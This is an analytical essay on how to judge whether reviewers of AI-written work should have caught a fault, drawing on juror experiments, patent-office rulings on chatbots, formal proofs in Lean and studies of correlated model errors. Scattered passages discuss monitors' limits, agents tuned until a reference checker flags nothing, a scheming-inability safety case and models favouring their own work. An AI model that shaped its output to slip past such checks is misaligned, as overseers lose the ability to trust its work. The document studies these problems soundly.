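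Ghanem also suggests comparing how often overseers override the machine with how often it is wrong. An overseer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing it. Overseers should record their own judgment before they see the machine's, so that its answer does not influence theirs. The organisation should keep the seeded faults secret and replace them regularly, or people and models will learn to recognise them.

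### Faults that nobody can plant

People can only plant faults they can think of. When a model is better than every available expert, its remaining faults may be ones no expert would have thought of, so a high catch rate on seeded faults is weak evidence that reviewers would catch the remaining ones. Even for less capable systems, seeded faults can be easier to catch than real ones, because an agent and its reviewer tend to struggle with the same things.

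Ghanem uses a formula from older research on software reliability to describe this. Let b be the probability that the builder makes a fault in a given situation and t the probability that the reviewer misses it. Across all situations, the share of work that contains a fault the reviewer misses is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is an average and Cov, the covariance, is positive if b and t tend to be high in the same situations. Suppose that half of an agent's changes are simple, with faults in 1% of them, and reviewers miss 20% of those faults. The other half are intricate, with faults in 9%, and reviewers miss 80%. The averages are 5% and 50%, which suggests that 2.5% of all changes will contain an undetected fault. The true figure is 3.7%, because most of the faults are in the changes that reviewers find hardest.

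A company can check for this by comparing how often reviewers miss seeded faults with how often they miss the agent's own. If they miss 40% of the seeded faults and 70% of the agent's, the ratio is 1.75, and the seeded test overstates how many of the agent's faults reviewers catch. But the comparison can include only the agent's faults that somebody eventually found, so the true ratio may be higher.

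The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, shows the same limit. According to Ghanem, autonomous systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, or 86%. They also found 18 real ones that nobody had known about. Nobody can calculate a catch rate for the real vulnerabilities, because nobody knows how many the software contained.

The overlap between reviewers' findings can give a rough estimate of how many faults they all missed. Suppose one engineer finds ten faults in a program and another independently finds eight, four of which are the same. The second engineer found 40% of the first one's faults. If she also found about 40% of all the faults, there are probably about 20 in total, and since the two engineers have found 14, about six remain. This estimate is too low if the engineers tend to miss the same faults, and it leaves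 out any fault that neither could have found.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a blind spot that many AI systems share. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several leading models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak knew about only because he had deleted the information himself. Clinicians also seem to have trouble with omissions, so adding a person to a group of AI reviewers might not help much to catch them.

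In some work, even an expert who sees an alleged fault can't confirm it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One accepted a criticism as "reasonable" while admitting to not being an expert in the procedure concerned. Others credited the AI with valid points that the human reviewers had missed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some research tasks depend on judgments about which human experts disagree, such as how much a particular experiment proves, and that dividing the work into smaller pieces may leave some of those judgments just as hard. A choice between two fifteen-year drug programmes depends on such judgments. Nobody could write an answer key for it, so reviewers' catch rate can't be measured. Formal proof can expose faults that every reader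 missed, but only in work that people can state precisely enough for a computer to check.

Even a measured catch rate can't determine the threshold above which engineers should be blamed for missing a fault. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% would blame fewer careful engineers, but it would also excuse engineers for missing faults that most of their colleagues would have caught. The choice depends on whether it is worse to punish a careful engineer or excuse a careless one, and by how much. People can reasonably disagree about that even if they accept every measurement. Lowering the threshold also doesn't, by itself, find more faults. If a journal had told Schroter's reviewers that it would hold them responsible for missing any error with a catch rate above 25%, it would have had grounds to blame many more of them, but quite possibly the same six errors in each paper would have gone undetected.

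## Reviewers who use AI, and AI in the reviewer's place

As engineers come to rely on AI tools, catch rates measured on people working alone will apply to fewer real reviews. An inquiry into the double payments could assume that the competent reviewer had an AI tool, or it could replace that reviewer with a machine. It could also keep the human reviewer and use a model to predict what that person would have noticed. Any of these approaches could still make the standard too lenient, by excusing everyone for the flaws that strong models leave behind, or too strict, by blaming people for nearly all harm however carefully they worked.

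### Specifying the assisted reviewer

The tools engineers commonly use may determine which one the engineer should have had, but the inquiry also has to specify the tool's version, its instructions, the files it could read, how long it ran and how it displayed its findings. The same model could help a great deal if it shows one serious warning at the top of the screen, but hardly at all if it lists that warning below eighty remarks about style.

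The company controls most of these settings. Suppose its confidentiality rules stop the tool from reading the second data centre's configuration. With this restriction, 35 of 100 competent engineers would catch the double-payment flaw, compared with 80 if the tool had full access. If the threshold for fault is 50%, the engineer is not at fault for missing the flaw, but the company may be at fault for restricting the tool. An inquiry that judged both by the full-access figure would blame the engineer for the company's decision.

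The engineer still has to run the tool and read what it reports. The hardest cases are those where the tool flagged the flaw and the engineer approved the change anyway.

### Overruling an AI that turns out to be right

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Bernstein and colleagues studied how people judge this kind of disagreement. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

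The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors heard about AI | Share siding with the patient |
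|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors knew how often it misses | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Some of the increase when the AI found the bleed may be reasonable. An alert gives a radiologist more to go on, so more of their colleagues would presumably have caught the bleed with the same alert. A juror who applies a reviewer standard should therefore expect more of the assisted radiologist.

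But the jurors saw only one alert, and it was correct. The simulator in the earlier example raised 504 alerts in a year, and only four were real. An engineer who dismissed one of them without reading it would have a more than 99% chance of being right. That engineer would still be careless, but investigators who hear only about the alert before the accident will greatly overestimate how strong a warning it was. The false discovery rate, which is the share of alerts that are false, provides the missing context.

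The drop to one third concerns a different error rate, the false omission rate, which is the share of scans marked clear by the AI that contain an abnormality. Bernstein thinks people imagine AI to be nearly perfect and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn otherwise. Another possible explanation is that jurors heard that the AI seldom misses anything and concluded that this bleed must have been hard to see. An experiment that varied the rate could distinguish between the two, because a high rate should help the radiologist at least as much as a low one if Bernstein is right, but only a low rate would help if the other explanation is right.

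In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist missed the bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, and 53% faulted one who read it twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that the team reused the hypothetical case from its earlier work. Compared with the results of that work, the second reading brought blame roughly back to its level without AI.

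The second reading did not help the patient in this story. It may still be a fair sign of care, but a hospital could require two readings mainly to protect itself, and staff could rush through the second. A second reading also takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality, or how well the results predict real cases.

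Radiologists who have worked with such tools may worry less than these figures suggest they should. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an interview study of a chest X-ray system in Britain's National Health Service, found that some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it. They could see a patient's history and earlier images, while the software judged each X-ray in isolation. The patients interviewed did not yet see liability as a problem, but expected people to become less tolerant of errors as the software improved.

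### Agreement with AI as a defence

Price and colleagues argued that American law might discourage doctors from following AI advice, because doctors who depart from standard care take a legal risk. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this with members of the American and German public and with German doctors, since German courts rely on experts from the medical profession.

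Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's AI system, which recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one. The doctor then accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the decision "could have been made by other reasonably careful medical practitioners", which is close to a reviewer standard. The table groups the average ratings by the dose Ella received.

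| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose, whichever dose the doctor chose. They also rated the doctor 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. Ella was harmed in every version, so doctors got credit for agreeing with the AI even when following its advice had hurt her. German doctors judged a colleague most harshly for giving a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice.

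These differences are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues also report that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference within half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the American sample, that is about 0.8 points. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treat as a real difference, was smaller, at 0.71 points. The equivalence result therefore rules out only fairly large effects. The exclusion rules also removed nearly half of the American participants and about a third of the doctors.

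Together, these ratings and Bernstein's results suggest that a reviewer who wants to avoid blame should usually agree with the AI. Radiology Business quotes a similar concern that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with the AI.

### Using the tool and doubting it

The reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* supports a duty to use a cheap and reliable review tool even if many companies don't use it. Automation bias is a reason to limit what that duty requires. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists usually went wrong when the AI did. A rule that punished them for overriding the AI but never for following it would probably make this worse.

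Suppose a tool catches 80% of the faults in payment code, and an engineer working independently would catch 30% of the rest. Together they catch 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%. If the engineer accepts the tool's answer, the total falls to 80%. The engineer adds those six percentage points only if willing to object when the tool reports nothing.

Dismissing an alert is a different decision. Let p be the probability that a flagged change really has a serious flaw, L the loss from releasing it, and C the cost of holding back a sound change. The engineer should hold the change if

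p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

If releasing flawed code does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the engineer should hold any change whose probability of being flawed is above 1/101, or about 1%. The simulator's alerts are real in 4 cases out of 504, or 0.8%, so an engineer with no other information would be slightly better off releasing the change. If flawed code does 200 times as much harm, the cutoff falls to about 0.5% and the engineer should hold the change. In practice, the engineer can revise the probability by reading the alert, so we should expect the engineer to do at least that.

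An inquiry could judge whether an engineer was wrong to dismiss an alert by giving 20 other engineers the same change, with all the alerts that appeared beside it, and counting how many hold the change back. This is fairer than showing them only the correct alert. A company could also require engineers to write a sentence explaining why they dismissed a serious alert, and send the most serious alerts to a colleague. An engineer who gave a sensible reason but turned out to be wrong would be in a much better position than one who dismissed the alert without giving a reason.

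When a reviewer misses a flaw that their AI tool didn't flag, investigators should ask how many engineers would have caught it while using the same tool and seeing no warning. Otherwise, the reviewer can be fully excused just because the tool found nothing.

If the standard assumes a reviewer who uses AI, it becomes less lenient as models improve, because the reviewer's tools can improve too. AI assistance helps least with flaws that both the coding agent and the reviewer's tool overlook. If investigators treat every correct alert as inexcusable to ignore, the engineer becomes liable for almost everything the tool flags, including a real fault among 500 false alarms.

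### Naming a model as the standard

Abbott would eventually let a machine represent the skilled person directly. A machine reviewer has to be defined more exactly than a human one, but this is also easier to do. Under one possible rule, the company should have caught a flaw if a named reference model, in the version available on 1 March, flags it in at least 10 of 20 runs. In each run, the model would get the 400 lines, the surrounding code, the test results and an hour of computing time, and would be asked only whether the change was safe to release. The rule would also need to limit false alarms, for example to one in ten sound changes.

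This would settle most of the attributes that audit and AI rules don't specify. An inquiry could measure the result in an afternoon, and both sides could repeat the measurement. But 20 runs of a model are more like one engineer reading the code on 20 different days than like 20 engineers. The runs share the same training, so if that training left out how payments can be duplicated, the model may miss the flaw every time. Testing with several companies' models, as Abbott prefers for patents, would give more variety.

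Such a rule would come close to strict liability if it applied to the engineer personally. It makes more sense as a duty on the company to run the reference model and deal with what it flags. A regulator could verify compliance from logs, without guessing how attentive anyone was.

The risk is then that the standard is too lenient, because nobody is held responsible for faults the reference model misses. Developers will also train their systems against that model. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 faults and the reference model catches 90. The developer adjusts the agent until the reference model flags nothing. This removes 70 of the 90 faults, but the other 20 remain in a form the reference model doesn't detect. Customers are better off with 30 faults instead of 100, but the standard holds nobody responsible for those 30.

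A regulator could keep a second model secret and use it to test changes that the public model had approved. It would be unfair to blame a company for failing a test it could not run. But if the secret model found many faults that the public one had missed, the regulator would know to replace the public one.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A reference model is most useful when it fails on different things from the model it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far models' mistakes overlap, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard 2 and Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. For each pair of models, it takes only the questions both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. This leaves out the agreement any two good models would show by both being right.

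If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would pick the same one a third of the time. The paper finds substantial correlation between models' errors, and more of it between more accurate models. This is a problem for using AI as a reviewer, because the strongest available models are the natural candidates, and their mistakes overlap most with those of the strong models they would review.

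Suppose an agent gives 100 wrong answers, and the reference model would itself be wrong on 40 of those questions. The reference model objects whenever its own answer differs from the agent's. If a third of its 40 wrong answers match the agent's, it accepts about 13 of the 100 errors and catches about 87. If three quarters match, it accepts 30 and catches 70. The reference model is equally accurate in both cases, so its benchmark score would not reveal the difference.

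Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem. Some wrong options mislead people as well as models, and when an answer key is mistaken, two accurate models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Code review has no list of options, and its nearest equivalent is a shared assumption, such as that only one data centre is ever active. Using different systems does help. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the systems together caught more planted errors than the best one did alone, though none of them caught certain omissions.

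A model can also overrate its own work, as Hong's evaluation found. The payment company would have this problem if it asked a model to choose between an engineer's repair of the retry code and the model's own. Removing the names would help only if the model's preference depended on them, and it might depend on the style or the reasoning instead. The company could test for this bias by having the model compare pairs in which outside engineers had already established that the human version was better.

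Using a reviewer model from a different developer is a sensible precaution, though the two models may still make the same mistakes. The useful evidence is how often the reviewer catches the other model's actual faults.

### Auditing the reference model

Somebody has to decide whether a reference model is good enough and when to replace it. The coding agent's developer has a reason to favour a model that passes the agent's work. The company that sells the reference model has a reason to keep it in the rule, since every payment company would have to buy it. Banks' rules on effective challenge would keep both out of the decision and give it to people with the authority to withdraw the model.

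These auditors don't have to be better reviewers than the model, because they can test it on cases with known answers. They could plant faults, collect real faults that were discovered after the model's training ended, and mix both with changes found to be sound after careful examination. Older public incidents are less useful, since the model may have learned the answers from published reports.

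The auditors should break down the results by who wrote the code. A reference model might catch 85% of faults planted by people but only 50% of those made by an agent from the same developer. An overall figure of 75% would hide the weakness that matters most to companies using that agent. The auditors would need to repeat the test whenever either model changed. They should use a third model to mark the answers only if they have tested it in the same way.

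If an audit finds a serious weakness in the official model, the model's past approvals are also in doubt. A company that ran the model in good faith has a strong defence against blame, but the approved changes are still in use, so it would have to review them again by another method. The rule should state who pays for that review.

For faults that neither people nor models have recognised, a machine reviewer leaves the standard roughly where a human reviewer did.

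### ChatGPT and the spinning machine

Someone who wants to keep the human standard might ask a model what a competent human would have thought. A European patent owner tried something similar and lost in *T 1193/23*, which the EPO Boards of Appeal decided on 15 April 2025. The patent covered a method for safely starting or stopping the rotor in a yarn-spinning machine. The machine checks the control system for the rotor's magnetic bearing, or the data connection to the motor, and blocks or stops the rotor if something is wrong.

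An earlier patent described a machine that measured the air gap in the bearing and switched off the drive if the gap went outside set limits. Rieter, which owned the patent in dispute, argued that this was continuous monitoring, whereas to "check" something meant to test it once. It told the Board that ChatGPT's answers confirmed this interpretation. Its representatives read the long answers aloud at the hearing, partly in note form, and did not file them in writing.

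The Board could not consider the exact answers because they were not on file, and it found them irrelevant anyway, since a patent's words mean what the skilled person would understand by them. Despite chatbots' growing popularity, users don't know what data an answer is based on, and the answer can change with the context and the exact wording of the question, so nobody can assume that it correctly reflects how a specialist in the field understood a term at the relevant date. The Board suggested technical literature as better evidence, but Rieter had supplied none for the distinction it wanted to draw. According to IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025), the Board revoked the patent.

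The Board cited an earlier decision, T 206/22. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* explains that neither board regarded a chatbot as equivalent to a skilled person, who specialises in a well-defined field. They also objected that a chatbot may draw on documents published long after the relevant date. In a third case, T 0535/21, a party submitted Microsoft Copilot's answer about whether microcontrollers are more secure than microprocessors. That board accepted that the answer might be correct but wanted independent sources, and pointed to Copilot's own warning that its statements could be wrong.

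Some of these objections apply to people too. Nobody has a full list of what an expert witness has read, and the wording of a question can change an expert's answer. But the other side can question the expert at the hearing. It could question a model even more thoroughly by rerunning it with different wording. To do that, it would need the version, the settings and the full conversation, and Rieter's opponent had none of these.

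T 1193/23 is also narrower than some of its publicity suggests, because it concerned the meaning of words in a patent and did not decide whether the skilled person may use AI to solve a technical problem. Someone could still use a chatbot to find a textbook and submit the textbook. In the payment inquiry, a chatbot's opinion that "a competent engineer would have noticed" deserves as little weight as ChatGPT's definition of "check". The equivalent of technical literature would be the guidance engineers used in March, or reviews of the code by people who had not heard about the accident.

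### A conventional person inside an examining tool

The USPTO is building generative AI tools for its examiners. Officials said at a public briefing that these tools apply the conventional skilled-person standard, which doesn't assume that the person has a wide-ranging AI tool (Messinger, in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*). The office requires this in its contracts for developing the tools and is watching the courts for any change. The tools will fit into the examiners' existing software and analyze, among other things, the meaning of patent claims, how they compare with the prior art, and obviousness.

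Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* reports that ordinary examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination. The USPTO had given supervisory examiners an approved tool in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025 to test whether it improved quality or saved time.

The contract requirement settles the legal standard the office wants, and it avoids raising the level of skill just because the examiner has better software. But it doesn't establish that the tools apply that standard correctly. A model with broad technical knowledge may easily connect two distantly related documents, and must then judge whether a person with ordinary creativity would have made the same connection. The office could test this with old applications on which experienced examiners agreed, including some whose inventions became common knowledge only later. If the tool rated those inventions obvious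 much more often than examiners had at the time, it would be applying a higher standard than the contract required.

### Querying a model from the relevant date

*Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, explores a way around the problem of later knowledge. A patent office could keep copies of old models and query one that was public before the patent's filing date. For an application filed in September 2023 or later, it could use Llama 2, which Meta released earlier in 2023. More than two million models are available on the repository Hugging Face, and anyone can download one and run it years later.

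In their version, the skilled person is still human but may use the archived model at one stage of the European problem-solution approach, to solve the technical problem once the examiner has stated it. If the model produces the patented solution, the invention may be obvious.

Gierse and colleagues don't assume that patent offices should do this. On one view they discuss, the skilled person is a legal fiction, so running an experiment with a real machine confuses two kinds of inquiry. An answer that a model could have given in 2023 but never did is also not prior art, just like an article that somebody could have written but didn't. An intermediate position is to treat the model's output like an expert's opinion, and to ask whether the skilled person would have used the model as well as whether they could have. The prevailing view in autumn 2025 was that the European skilled person did not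 yet routinely use generative AI.

Even with the right model, the output is partly random. The user sets a "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary, and a seed number, which determines the random choices in a particular run. Suppose an archived model produces the patented solution in 2% of runs. A competitor who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing the solution at least once:

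1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The competitor could present that single answer as proof that the invention was obvious, while the patent owner could present ten runs that didn't produce it. A fair test would fix the number of runs and the required share of successes in advance and report every result. Gierse and colleagues leave open what that share should be and who should run the test. The patent office, the parties or an independent expert could do it. Someone also has to check whether an answer would work, since models sometimes produce plausible nonsense.

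The parties have even more freedom in choosing the prompt, and their choice can introduce hindsight. Because examiners state the problem only after reading the invention, the archived model receives a question that nobody had asked at the time. Gierse and colleagues note that this could make the model look more capable than it was.

Code review largely avoids that difficulty. In March the engineer had to judge whether the change was safe to release, and an inquiry can ask a model from March the same question. The company can also preserve the prompt its review tool used, so that neither side can write one that favors its case.

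A model's release date may still be a poor guide to how recent its training data was. A model released in March may have been trained on nothing published after the previous September, in which case it would lack a January warning about duplicate payments that an engineer had read. The inquiry could give the model the documents that engineers had received since September, as long as it supplied all of them and not just the relevant one. If the developer has since withdrawn the model behind the company's review tool, the only substitute may be a downloadable model of the same age, which could differ considerably from the original.

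Using an archived model excludes later knowledge but doesn't lower the level of skill. The model's performance is good evidence of what an assisted reviewer's tools could do in March, but not of what an ordinary engineer would have noticed.

### Can a model imitate an ordinary reviewer?

An inquiry could instruct a current model to forget everything after March and review the code like an engineer with five years' experience. The model would have to ignore information it has and overlook the same flaws that people do, even when it can detect them. Fischhoff's participants were bad at reconstructing what they would have known before learning an outcome. A model may be better or worse at this, but a review worded as instructed doesn't show that the model has succeeded.

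To test whether a model can set aside later knowledge, researchers could tell it to answer as of March and compare it with a model archived that month. Both would review flaws of a type that engineers already knew about in March and flaws of a type that researchers first described in June. Suppose each model reviews every flaw 20 times. On average, the archived model flags the older type in 10 runs and the newer type in 4, while the current model flags them in 11 and 18. If the current model were simply a stronger reviewer, it should have improved on both types. The large gain on the newer type alone suggests that it is still using what it learned after March.

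A model's estimates of what less skilled reviewers would catch have to be compared with what people actually catch. The payment company already has catch rates for its seeded faults, so it could ask the model to predict them without showing it the results. The predictions have to match the real rates for each fault. Suppose real engineers catch one fault 55% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the model predicts 30% for each. The average prediction is correct, but applying a 50% threshold to these predictions would excuse everyone who missed the first fault, even though most of their colleagues would have caught it.

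Running the imitation many times doesn't solve this problem, because the runs differ mostly in random word choices. Real engineers differ because they have worked on different systems and remember different accidents. Twenty simulated engineers may all notice the flaw, or all miss it, when real ones would split six to fourteen. A model trained on records of real reviews might reproduce more of that variety, but it would need new records as engineers changed their tools and habits.

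If the imitation passed such tests, it could estimate catch rates for thousands of faults that no company could afford to put before human reviewers. Engineers would also be held to a human standard, not blamed for failing to match a machine. But with an accurate imitation of an unaided engineer, nearly every miss would be excused once the remaining flaws were beyond unaided engineers. If the imitation instead recognised the flaws itself and wrongly predicted that ordinary engineers would too, they would be blamed for almost everything they missed, even though the standard would still appear to be human.

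## Standards that do not depend on a reviewer's skill

Using a model that imitates an ordinary engineer is still an attempt to work out what a reviewer would have caught. Regulators could avoid that question by requiring a mechanical check, obliging developers to produce work that people can check, regulating how companies run their reviews, or making somebody pay for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. All of these still need competent people, but usually for a narrower task than finding every flaw in a stronger system's work.

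### A proof that nobody has read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Someone reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 23 years to finish it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

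The maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. They explain why in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. One of these programs finished in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

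A checking program applies fixed logical rules to each step, so its result doesn't depend on how clever the author was or whether the person running it understands the argument. The program itself could be faulty, and Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, so the communities used several checkers. Two of these have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

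People are still far from understanding the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI models. As he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the guide reduces the result to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. The proof is correct, but it would fail a standard that required a competent reader to follow it.

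Mechanical checking can also find mistakes that expert readers missed. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. The company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of the problems this exposed in the published work as minor, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, but lists 34 more serious deviations.

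The largest of them concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The flaw had stood for nearly 40 years, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Axiom's team proved the theorem by another route, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Under a reviewer standard, a reader who missed the flaw would probably have been blameless, since so many other specialists had missed it too, but the checker rejected the step.

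### What people still have to check

A checker can establish that a proof is valid, but people have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right, and Lean accepts them as a meaningful statement. The statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

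Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous. If the author added the condition that c is smaller than a, then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, so the theorem would be true and almost trivial to prove. The checker would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think that Fermat's Last Theorem had a very short proof.

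The risk of such a mistake was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib sixteen months before the proof appeared. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording, and they had no particular proof to fit it to.

There is less reason to trust the statement of the classification. It depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a badly defined group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false. But a proof would not reveal a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove.

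Sometimes the formal theorem is visibly different from the one the paper advertises. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and anyone who knows Lean can see the difference, but someone who knows only that the paper "has Lean code" could easily be misled.

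A competent reviewer is therefore still necessary, but has much less to check. An expert can easily read a vetted definition and a one-line theorem, even when no expert could read the proof. A reviewer standard would work well here, because experts can catch a high share of wrong statements however strong the model that proved them. It would work less well where the statement alone takes 10,000 lines, as it currently does for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

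### Why most safety questions have no checker

Some properties of software can be proved in the same way. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for writing access rules. The proofs apply to a model of Cedar written in Lean and would be of little use if the code customers run behaved differently, so engineers also run the model and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results.

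The payment company could try this too. Its specification might require that the system never charge a payment more than once, whatever happens on the network. An engineer would then have to describe formally what can happen on the network. If that description assumes only one data centre is ever active, the system can satisfy the specification and still charge 60,000 customers twice. The specification is also incomplete, because a system that never charges anyone would satisfy it. Someone has to think of both problems, though a page of assumptions is easier to review than 400 lines of code.

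Most questions about AI safety are much harder to put in this form. A developer may want to show that a model will not manipulate its users, or will not cause severe harm if employees give it access to their tools. Manipulation has no agreed formal definition, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to supply their own definition of severe harm before they could begin. Even with perfect definitions, a proof would need an accurate model of the people and institutions the system affects.

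Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, identify a more basic limit. If two situations leave the same record inside a system but only one is acceptable, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they read the same record. In their example, an invented reference in a scientific paper can look just like a real one, and only a search of the literature will distinguish them. Formal verification likewise takes the specification as given, and a person or institution has to decide whether the specification matches what they want.

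Mechanical checking works best for parts of a system whose requirements people can state exactly, such as access rules, payment records and proofs. A regulator could reasonably require it for those parts. Requiring it for everything would mostly encourage developers to prove the properties that are easy to state.

### Making developers show that their work can be checked

Patent applicants must describe their invention well enough for others to understand it. If they fail this duty, called enablement, they don't get a valid patent, however brilliant the invention is. AI developers could have a similar duty. Companies would not be allowed to rely on a type of AI work unless competent reviewers could check it with the information, tools and time they will actually have.

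Under a reviewer standard, a catch rate of 30% excuses the engineer who missed the double payments, but under a duty to make work checkable, it counts against the developer and the company. They would have to measure the catch rate with planted faults before release. If too few engineers found the faults, the developer could have the agent write smaller changes, list its assumptions, or supply a test that cuts the connection between the data centres. If that raised the catch rate to 80%, the company could start using the agent for payment code.

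This rule still includes a competent reviewer, but the reviewer's skill is fixed at an ordinary level, like that of the skilled person in patent law. A stronger model would still have to produce work that reviewers at that level could check.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives some idea of what developers would have to provide. It recommends that outsiders get a description of the decision the safety case supports, the conditions under which people will use the system, and the underlying hazard analysis. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. They also wanted to know how long it would remain valid, since developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked.

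The developer would have to provide things that reviewers can test independently of the model's explanation, such as runnable tests, original data and sources they can look up. The explanation alone would not be enough, because an engineer who reads a false explanation of the payment code may believe it, whereas a chemist who follows a false recipe in a patent will find that it doesn't work. Li and colleagues note that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist. A reader can't tell from the paper alone whether a cited work exists, but can check in a minute with a working link.

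The main objection is that the duty would stop people using work that is good but hard to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be unusable if only human reading counted, so the rule would have to accept a mechanical check instead. The choice between two fifteen-year drug programmes is harder. No reviewer can check the model's recommendation, but the company has to choose anyway, and nobody can check its own scientists' reasoning much better. If the model has usually been right about similar, shorter programmes, ignoring it could lead to deaths. A sensible rule might let the company consider the recommendation, provided the company does not describe it as reviewed and can stop the programme if early results are poor.

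### Training models to write checkable work

Developers can train models to be easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with grade-school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

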